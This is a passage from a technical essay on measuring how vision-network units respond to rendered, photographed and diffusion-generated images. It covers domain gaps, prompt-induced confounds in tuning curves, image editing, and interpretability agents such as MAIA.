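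Aubry and Russell also tested whether photographs and renders of the same view produce similar activations. For each of 1,000 photographs of chairs, they found the most similar render among 144 views of each of their 1,261 chair models. They measured similarity by the dot product of AlexNet's activations, reduced to 1,000 dimensions. The chosen render was within 20° of the chair's true orientation for 60% of the photographs with pool5, 39% with fc6 and 26% with fc7. A random direction would be that close 11% of the time if all directions were equally common, though photographers probably prefer some views.

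For the photographs whose orientation pool5 had matched correctly, people compared the chair in the photograph with the one in the matched render. They agreed that the style was a fair match in 75% of cases and an exact match in 18%. Pool5 therefore encodes orientation and style in partly the same way for photographs and renders. The method only ranks renders against one another, so it would work even if the photographs excited many units much more strongly than the renders did.

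### A bowl and a lemon

Accuracy on plain renders can differ from accuracy on photographs in either direction. Before their experiments, Leclerc and colleagues rendered one 3D model for each of 16 ImageNet classes in an easy pose on a white background. These are the ResNet-18's results for eight of them:

| Object | Plain renders | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
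| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |

Six of these eight objects were easier to recognise in renders than in photographs. There could still have been a domain gap, because an easier scene can more than make up for an unfamiliar look. For example, ImageNet photographs show many different lemons, often partly hidden or in cluttered places, while the renders show one lemon with nothing around it.

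The low score for the bowl may not come from rendering either. The bowl and the mug were among the objects with better agreement in the room test. If both experiments used the same bowl, photographs of it were hard for the classifier in much the same scenes as renders were. In that case, the more likely cause is the bowl itself, which may differ from ImageNet's bowls in its shape or because it is empty. A render is therefore best compared with a photograph of the same object rather than with photographs of its class.

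### The default render as a reference

The same problem affects the scores for PUG: ImageNet. According to *PUG*, DINOv2 features allow a classifier to recognise 84.5% of ImageNet photographs but only 35.0% of the renders with varied textures. It would be wrong to attribute the whole loss of 49.5 points to texture. Let A_photo be the accuracy on photographs, A₀ the accuracy on renders with every factor at its default value, and A_k the accuracy when factor k varies. Then

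A_photo − A_k = (A_photo − A₀) + (A₀ − A_k)

The first bracket contains the domain gap plus any difference in how typical the objects are, and the second contains the effect of the factor. Texture would account for 45 of the 49.5 points if A₀ were 80%, but only 5 if A₀ were 40%. The published score is the same in both cases, but a developer would draw opposite conclusions about whether the model depends on texture.

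The same comparison works for a single unit, using its average response instead of accuracy. However, A₀ − A_k measures the effect of texture only in renders, and only matching photographs can show whether the effect is as large in photographs.

### A million photographs and their simulated copies

The MPI3D dataset provides such matching photographs. Gondal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built a closed black cage in which a robotic arm holds 3D-printed objects. They varied seven factors: six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions of each of the arm's two joints. They photographed all 1,036,800 combinations.

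They then made two simulated copies of the whole set from the design files they had used to build the cage and print the objects. One copy uses ray tracing and hand-tuned materials, and the researchers consider its images practically indistinguishable by eye from the photographs. The other is deliberately simple.

In their own experiments, they trained 270 variational autoencoders rather than recognition models. These small networks compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, and the hope was that each number would follow one factor. Networks trained on either simulated set separated the factors much worse on photographs than on the images they had learned from. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) later tested two methods on the realistic copy and reports a similar loss from renders to photographs and from photographs to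 renders. The better method scored 0.95 on renders and 0.49 on photographs when it was trained on renders (1 is perfect). When it was trained on photographs, it scored 0.96 on photographs and 0.56 on renders.

So two images can look the same to a person and still produce different responses in a network. But this result is weak evidence about large vision models. An autoencoder trained on images of only one cage can rely on details such as the exact pixels where the arm appears, and a small error in the simulated camera would then disrupt its output. A model trained on millions of varied photographs is less likely to depend on such details.

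The ranking of methods did carry over. When Gondal and colleagues chose the training method and settings that worked best on the realistic renders, their choice beat a random one on photographs 72% of the time, where 50% would mean the renders were no help. Choosing on the simple renders did slightly better, at 78%. More realism evidently isn't always necessary for deciding which of two models is better, even if it matters for the exact value of a response.

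MPI3D would also suit a test of single units, in which an experimenter runs matching photographs and renders through a current model and calculates d and E for every unit. All three sets are full factorial, so the variance shares would also be directly comparable, without the differences in objects and views that complicate the ETH-80 result. None of the studies described here has run this test. The objects are simple and the background is nearly empty, so the results might not extend to units that detect fur or faces.

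### Measurements in newer models

Recent work mostly compares whole embeddings. Such a comparison needs a reference, because two collections of real images also differ from each other. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which uses an image generator to make artificial computer screenshots, supplies one by dividing distances:

ρ = (distance between synthetic and real images) / (median distance between real collections)

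The distances are between sets of embeddings from Qwen, a vision-language model. In one comparison of Ubuntu screenshots, the distance was 0.266 and ρ was 1.99, so the synthetic images were about twice as far from the real ones as real collections typically are from one another. A comparison of macOS screenshots gave a larger distance, 0.355, but a ρ of only 1.01. Judged by distance alone, the macOS images would have seemed less realistic than the Ubuntu ones.

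*AutoGUIWorld* also trained classifiers to tell the collections apart. They scored about 1.00 at separating synthetic images from real ones, but also 0.95 to 1.00 at separating one real collection from another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier's ability to separate renders from photographs is therefore a weak objection to a tuning curve. Comparing a unit's d with the difference in its average response between two collections of photographs would be more informative.

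*SynGallery* (2026) tested renders more directly, using paintings. In a plot of DINOv3 embeddings, catalogue photographs of the paintings formed compact clusters, while renders covered a broader region that included areas near many visitors' photographs. Training on renders alone also gave better recognition than training on the same number of catalogue photographs. The renders' greater variety seems to have mattered more than their artificiality. But paintings are flat and easy to render well, and the paper compared the embeddings only by eye.

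*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) comes closest to measuring the gap unit by unit, though it compares photographs with images from generators such as Stable Diffusion rather than renders. In one comparison, it lists 38 of 64 neurons in a convolutional network as less active for the generated images, with average drops of up to 1.22. If each neuron were equally likely to go up or down, 38 or more would be less active about one time in ten, so the count alone is not strong evidence that generated images suppress activity in general. The larger drops may still matter for individual neurons. Similar measurements for renders would show which units an experimenter can safely probe with them.

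### The dispute over natural stimuli

Neuroscientists had a similar argument about bars and gratings. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, defended artificial stimuli against the growing use of photographs and films to probe the visual system. They objected mainly that the properties of natural images are correlated in complex and poorly understood ways. As with the red cars on roads, a pattern that appears whenever a cell fires may only accompany what makes it fire. Separating the two requires assumptions about how the cell works, which is what the experiment was meant to find out.

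By 2005, researchers had added several mechanisms to the standard model of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), such as reduced sensitivity at high contrast and suppression by the surrounding image. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers found all of these with artificial stimuli and none with natural ones. Rust and Movshon proposed using artificial stimuli to build models and natural images to test them, except in higher visual areas, where so little is known that natural images may be the only way to begin.

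Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan argued for natural stimuli in the same year. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, their group (Felsen, Touryan and colleagues, 2005) first used responses to natural images to find the features that each V1 cell selects, then measured the cell's sensitivity to these features in natural images and in random patterns. Complex cells, which tolerate small shifts of a pattern, were markedly more sensitive to the same features in natural images, but simple cells were not. For a complex cell, a curve measured with random patterns could thus peak in the right place but underestimate the peak's height, as in the second row of the first table.

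The two camps agreed that the standard for understanding the early visual system is the ability to predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), which Dan and Rust both co-wrote, sets out this standard. Later experiments suggest that models built on artificial stimuli don't fully meet it. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* fitted one model to retinal cells' responses to random noise and another to their responses to natural films, and found that these stimulus-specific models predicted better.

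The size of the gap also depends on the stage of processing. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* describes how textures with natural statistics and noise with the same mix of orientations and spatial frequencies excite V1 cells equally on average, while the textures excite cells in the next area, V2, more strongly. In *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, however, V1 cells fell into two groups of similar size, one preferring textures and the other noise, each by about six impulses per second. These preferences largely cancel in the average, which is a good reason to measure the domain gap separately for each unit in a network as well.

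### Which arguments apply to networks

Rust and Movshon's argument about correlations largely applies to network units, as does their exception for poorly understood areas. Most units in a deep layer have no known description, so it makes sense to use photographs to find a candidate description before testing it with renders.

The case for natural stimuli is in one respect stronger for networks than for animals. Biologists can only estimate which images shaped an animal's visual system, but a network is trained on a definite set of images, even if its developer doesn't publish them. If nearly all of those images are photographs, renders fall outside the range of images that training adjusted the units for. This concern is smaller for models trained on images from the whole web, which include many frames from games and animated films.

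Other parts of the dispute matter less for networks. An animal can see only a limited number of images during a recording, so a biologist who shows more gratings has to show fewer photographs. A frozen network can process millions of both. Earlier images and fatigue don't affect its activations, which normally contain no random noise. If a tuning curve fails to predict a unit's responses to photographs, the remaining explanations are the domain gap, an interaction with a factor that the experimenter held fixed, or a wrong description of the unit.

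These explanations call for different follow-up experiments. If photographs of the rendered object give a different curve, the domain gap is the likely cause. If they give the same curve but photographs of other dogs don't, the problem lies in the choice of object or baseline, and more realistic rendering won't fix it. A finding can also fail to generalise from one set of renders to another, as when Ding's probes worked on rendered spheres but often failed on rendered scans of household objects.

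With photorealistic rendering, experimenters also have less need to choose between control and realism. They can now make controlled stimuli that people can't distinguish from photographs, yet most still use very artificial ones, according to the announcement of *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, a Vision Sciences Society symposium at which Movshon spoke. For networks, MPI3D suggests that it isn't enough for renders to look real to people, so an experimenter has to compare the network's responses to matching renders and photographs.

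## Rendered scenes compared with diffusion-generated images

Experimenters can now use diffusion models to generate the images they want without building a 3D scene. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. The images often look more like photographs than renders do. But measuring a tuning curve requires a series of images in which one factor changes by known amounts and everything else stays the same, and a renderer makes this much easier to achieve than a text prompt does.

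A renderer can turn the dog's head through the full range of azimuth in 10° steps, producing 36 images with known angles and the same fur, lamp and background. A prompt can specify "a dog facing left" or "a dog seen from behind", but no wording reliably gives 40° instead of 50°. Rewording the prompt to change the angle may also change the breed and the background, for example from a spaniel on a lawn to a terrier on a sofa. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) warn in *LANCE* that changing a single word can dramatically alter the whole image.

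### How a prompt distorts a tuning curve

Suppose a unit's response is the sum of one part that depends on the azimuth a and another that depends on everything else in the picture, b:

r = g(a) + h(b)

A renderer can change the viewing angle while keeping the rest of the scene fixed, so any difference in a unit's response between two angles comes from the angle. With generated images, the experimenter averages responses over many pictures made from the same prompt, but both the angle and the rest of the scene can still make the comparison misleading.

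If b varies with the prompt, the average of h varies too. Imagine a unit that responds 10 to any picture with grass in it and 0 to any other, and a generator that tends to show dogs in profile outdoors:

| Prompt | Images with grass | Average response |
|---|---:|---:|
| A dog facing left | 80% | 8 |
| A dog facing the camera | 30% | 3 |
| A dog facing right | 80% | 8 |

The curve has a peak at each profile, which seems to support the name "dog head in profile", although the unit doesn't respond to dogs. Using more images doesn't correct this error. With 100 images per prompt, the standard error of each average is below 0.5, so the false curve would look statistically reliable. The same kind of error can hide a real curve if the two parts change in opposite directions.

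The azimuth can also differ from the one in the prompt. Suppose another unit responds 10 to dogs facing left and 0 to dogs facing right, and a quarter of the images for each prompt show the dog facing the wrong way. The averages are then 7.5 and 2.5, so the unit looks less selective than it is. If the words "left" and "right" have no effect on the image, both averages are 5. This is a realistic worry for the early versions of Stable Diffusion, which use a text encoder from CLIP or an open reproduction of it. CLIP-type models distinguished left from right only at chance level in PUG: SPAR, although that test covered where an animal stands, not which way it faces.

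An experimenter could instead estimate the azimuth in each finished image and sort the images by that estimate. *Generating Images with 3D Annotations Using Diffusion Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best pose estimator tested on photographs of everyday objects came within 10° of the true orientation in 63% of cases. That is not accurate enough for a tuning curve with 10° steps. Sorting also doesn't control for the grass, which the experimenter would have to notice and label separately.

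### Control, range and realism

| | Rendering | Diffusion with a text prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of control | The renderer applies every setting exactly | Parts of the prompt may have no effect |
| Continuous factors | Steps of any size | A few words for each factor |
| Known ground truth | Every value is in the scene description | Someone has to measure what the image shows |
| Range of concepts | Whatever has a 3D model | Almost anything a caption can describe |
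| Realism | Depends on the model, materials and lighting | Often close to a photograph, with errors of its own |
| Cost of adding an object | Finding or building a model and aligning it | Writing a prompt |
| Overlap with the tested model's training data | Usually small | Possibly large |

*PUG* argues for rendering mainly on the points in the first, third and last rows. It says that generators quite often ignore parts of the prompt and may copy images from their training data, whereas the factors of a rendered scene are known. It also criticises a collection of photographs in which every image has a different background, because a failure could come from either the object or its surroundings. The same criticism applies to images generated from separate prompts.

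There are two strong arguments for using generated images instead of renders. Generators cover concepts for which nobody has built a 3D model, and renders have a distinctive look that can change a unit's responses. Generators have also improved a great deal since 2023, but this is a weaker argument when pose matters. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) still write in *AC3S* that popular text-to-image models lack reliable and precise 3D control.

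Copying is a smaller problem for tuning curves than the correlations the generator has learned, since a copied photograph is still a photograph and the unit's response to it is genuine. If dogs in profile usually stand on grass in the training photographs, they will tend to stand on grass in the generator's output. The unintended changes therefore tend to reproduce the same confounds that made the top photographs ambiguous and that the experimenter wanted to remove.

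### An edited caption

Editing an existing picture keeps more of the scene fixed than generating a new picture. In Prabhu and colleagues' LANCE method, a captioning model describes a photograph and a language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (from photo to painting, for example). Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption, reusing internal maps from the original to help preserve its layout.

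Edits to photographs from 15 ImageNet classes lowered the accuracy of four models by 4.2 to 8.0 points. Changes of background had the largest effect on the models' confidence. A ResNet-50 recognised the dog sled in a photograph with huskies, but not after an edit turned the huskies into schnauzers.

In one of three checks on their images, Prabhu and colleagues redrew the photographs without changing the captions, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the original. This rules out damage from the redrawing, but it can't reveal unintended changes introduced by an edit.

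The second check is an automatic filter that measures the cosine between the change in the image's CLIP embedding and the change in the caption's embedding. *PUG* reports the same cosine for renders in which only the factor named in the caption changed, and the average was low for every factor. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that something else changed. The filter is also a bad choice for studying units in CLIP itself, because it selects the test images using the responses of the model being tested.

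Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images. They gave 4.5 out of 5 for whether all changes were relevant to the edit, but 3.7 for whether the edit had succeeded, and only 3.3 for edits of the background. They found the original class label still plausible for 95% of the images. ConvNeXt, one of the four models, classified 85% of the original photographs correctly, so failing on just the other 5% of images would lower its accuracy by about 4 points, and its whole drop was 4.2. The 5% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 images, but it is large enough to make it unclear how much of the drop comes from the factors.

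Some edits introduced stereotypes. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. A unit that responded to bare, muscular arms would have seemed to respond to lifeguards. The researchers checked all 781 edited images for such problems and removed eight more.

### Backpacks in wheat fields

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated every image in *ImageNet-D* from scratch. They combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". Each prompt produces a new backpack, so the object changes along with its surroundings, and the images only resemble a full factorial grid of objects and backgrounds. Paid workers checked that they could recognise the object, but nobody checked that it stayed the same across images.

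The published set keeps only the 4,835 images that four chosen models all misclassified. Other models also did badly on them, with a ResNet-101 scoring 12.6%, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet photographs. This drop is weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds or textures, because the selection alone can produce such a drop. When Zhang and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs in the same way, a CLIP model scored 11.1% on them, lower than its 21.9% on the generated images.

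The images before selection are more informative about the generator. CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised 95.8% of those with varied backgrounds, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model of the same design recognised 33.0% of the PUG: ImageNet renders with varied backgrounds. The two tests use different classes and backgrounds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of over 60 points suggests that Stable Diffusion usually draws a typical, clearly visible backpack whatever the setting. A unit for backpacks is therefore likely to respond, but it is harder to measure how its response falls off for less typical backpacks, because the generator seldom draws them.

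### An agent that tests single neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring a unit's tuning curve. It introduces MAIA, a system in which GPT-4V, a vision-language model, writes short programs that experiment on one unit to find out what excites it. MAIA often starts with the 15 photographs that excite the unit most, proposes explanations, generates or edits images to test them, and records the responses. MIT describes a neuron for which MAIA proposed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible explanations. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the neuron's response.

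Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA describe 100 units in each of three models. To score each description, they had a language model use it to write prompts for new images, some that should excite the unit and some that shouldn't. MAIA's descriptions predicted the units' responses better than descriptions from a system shown only the top photographs, and often as well as descriptions by human experts. However, the contrasts were coarse, such as a Venetian mask against a red bus, so a description that was right about the object but wrong about its pose could have scored just as well. The scoring images also came from a generator, so they could repeat the unintended changes that had misled MAIA.

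A more practical test supports the method for questions about background. The researchers started with a classifier of four dog breeds whose training images showed each breed against its own kind of background. MAIA chose 22 of 50 neurons that it judged to respond to one breed regardless of the background. A new classifier that used only these 22 scored 83.7% on images with other pairings of breed and background. The original scored 73.1% with all 512 neurons, and 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method gave 75.7%. MAIA's experiments evidently identified some neurons that really are invariant to background, though the dog pictures were themselves synthetic.

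MAIA does not check whether an edit changed anything else in the image. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that both image tools sometimes failed to follow instructions. Requests to remove something worked less well than requests to replace it, so they told MAIA to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie. Switching to a better image generator, DALL-E 3, improved MAIA's descriptions, which shows that the image tools partly limited its performance.

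Later agents still use this approach. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can also generate and edit images from prompts. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label sparse-autoencoder features, and its instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits per experiment. With so few images, one unintended change can decide the result. Rott Shaham and colleagues had warned that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples and needs human supervision.

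### What editors change by accident

Image editors have improved since these studies, and newer benchmarks score what an editor preserves separately from whether it makes the requested change. In *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025), people compared edits made with and without a mask that guides the editor to the right region. The mask improved preservation of the rest of the image in 70% of samples. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) found that Qwen-Image-Edit tends to alter things the instruction doesn't mention, such as the look of a fox or a woman, and sometimes changes the viewpoint considerably. One technique for preserving content lowered the same editor's score for following instructions by 3.49 points, so there may be a trade-off between the two.

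A high score on such a benchmark wouldn't make an image safe for measuring a unit. *MTEdit* (2026), which covers several edits in a row, gives 8 out of 10 to an image with one or two minor unintended differences. In *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), a judge uses a checklist and deducts points for each visible fault. But a unit can react strongly to changes that people barely notice, as Cammarata and colleagues found with curve neurons.

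Pose causes a further problem. *GEditBench v2* (2026) has its judge check only the parts of the picture that weren't supposed to change, including for shifts in colour or lighting. This works for an instruction like "make the hydrant blue". When the instruction is to turn a dog, the judge ignores the dog, so it wouldn't penalise an edit that replaced one collie with another. Turning the dog also exposes fur and background that the original picture doesn't show, and the editor has to generate them.

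The unit's own responses would make a better check. An experimenter could redraw the original picture many times with no change or an irrelevant one, record how much the response varies, and count only larger differences as effects of the factor. For changes of colour or texture, the experimenter could also restore the original pixels outside the object. Each edit should start from the original picture, not the previous edit, or small errors will build up along the curve.

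### A render that guides the generator

Some methods combine the two kinds of image. Ma and colleagues' 3D-DST works in four steps:

1. Render a 3D model from a known camera position.
2. Reduce the render to a line drawing with an edge detector.
3. Write a prompt from the object's name and a language model's suggestions for the background and colours.
4. Give both to Stable Diffusion. A second network, ControlNet, reads the line drawing and adjusts the generator's internal activations so that the new image follows the lines.

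The render's camera position then serves as the generated image's pose label. A depth map, which records the distance to each visible point, can replace the line drawing, but Ma and colleagues found that line drawings gave better-looking images. They made the images as training data, and pretraining on them raised one classifier's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 84.6% to 89.0%. Pretraining on images generated from text prompts alone raised it only to 84.8%.

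How closely the image follows the lines depends on a strength setting λ:

f′ = f + λF

where f stands for the generator's activations and F for ControlNet's output. Ji and colleagues generated series of images with λ between 0.3 and 1. Below a certain threshold the lines had hardly any effect, and above it the object suddenly took on the right pose. Image quality, in contrast, fell gradually as λ rose, with blurred backgrounds and simplified textures. The best λ differed between classes and even between random starting points for the same line drawing, so Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose it for each image.

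If λ is below the threshold, the image doesn't match its pose label, which can distort a tuning curve. Choosing λ separately for each image avoids many of these errors, but if some angles need a higher λ than others, texture and background will become plainer at those angles, and a unit that responds to texture will seem to respond to pose. It would be safer to use one λ high enough for the whole series, though the images would be somewhat less realistic.

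Wrong poses are also more likely at some angles. Ma and colleagues report failures at uncommon viewpoints, such as a car seen from below, so the errors would be concentrated in one part of the tuning curve instead of spread across it. Front and back views may also get swapped, because a car has much the same outline from both, and the generator could draw headlights on the back if the input drawing has few inner lines. Comparing each image with its render, as Ji and colleagues do with an automatic similarity score, should catch some of these errors.

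The line drawing doesn't stop colour, lighting or background from changing between angles. Using the same prompt and starting noise for all angles should reduce these changes but won't prevent them. Since the render shows which pixels the object covers, the experimenter could also cut out the generated object and paste it onto one fixed background, though the object's colour and texture could still vary.

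### Generated objects in an ordinary renderer

Researchers can also reverse the order, using a diffusion model to make the 3D object and a renderer to make all the images. *Controllable Generation with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) traces the main technique to DreamFusion. DreamFusion starts with a crude 3D shape, renders it from a random direction and uses a text-to-image model to work out how the render should change to fit the prompt better. It then adjusts the shape and repeats these steps from other directions. Another approach generates several views of an object from a single picture and reconstructs the object from them. *3DStyle-Diffusion* (2023) changes only the appearance of an existing mesh, using the mesh's depth map to keep the new surface consistent with its shape.

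The finished object can't change between angles. The renderer turns it in exact steps, and the experimenter can inspect it from all sides before measuring anything. None of the studies described here has measured a unit's tuning curve this way, but the method would suit objects that no 3D library contains.

However, the object itself may be wrong. DreamFusion applies the same prompt to every viewing direction, so it also pushes the back of a dog's head towards the typical picture of a dog, which may give the head a second face. An azimuth curve for such a head could have a false peak at 180°. Generated surfaces can also contain painted-in shadows and highlights that stay in place when the lamp moves, which would distort a light-direction curve.

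| Method | Errors it removes | Errors it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion guided by edges or depth | Most wrong poses and the plain look of a simple render | Changes in colour, light and background between angles, and wrong poses in unusual views |
| Existing mesh with a generated surface | Changes between angles and dull materials | The need for a mesh, painted-in shadows and the remaining domain gap |
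| Generated 3D object | Changes between angles and the need for a ready-made mesh | Wrong shapes, painted-in shadows and the remaining domain gap |

### Which images suit which question

An experimenter should use a renderer to measure how a unit's response depends on azimuth, distance or light direction, even if the only object available is a generated one. Experimenters should also use a renderer to estimate variance shares and interactions, because the calculation assumes that the factors vary independently, which prompts can't guarantee.

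Generated images are better for finding which of several hundred things excite a unit, because adding an object such as an accordion, a bow tie or a plate of noodles takes only a new prompt rather than a new 3D model. Unintended changes in the images do less harm here, because the experimenter is looking for large differences in the unit's response and can test the few concepts that stand out using more images of each.

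Editing suits questions about a particular photograph, such as whether a unit would still respond to the dog in it if the collar were removed. Answering such a question with a renderer would require modelling the whole scene first.

Images guided by a render are most useful when a unit responds to photographs of dogs facing left but not to a rendered dog's head at any angle. The experimenter can take the line drawing of the same head at −90° and have the generator add realistic fur. If the unit then responds to many such images with different backgrounds, the render's surface probably lacked something. If it still doesn't respond, the experimenter can change the head next.
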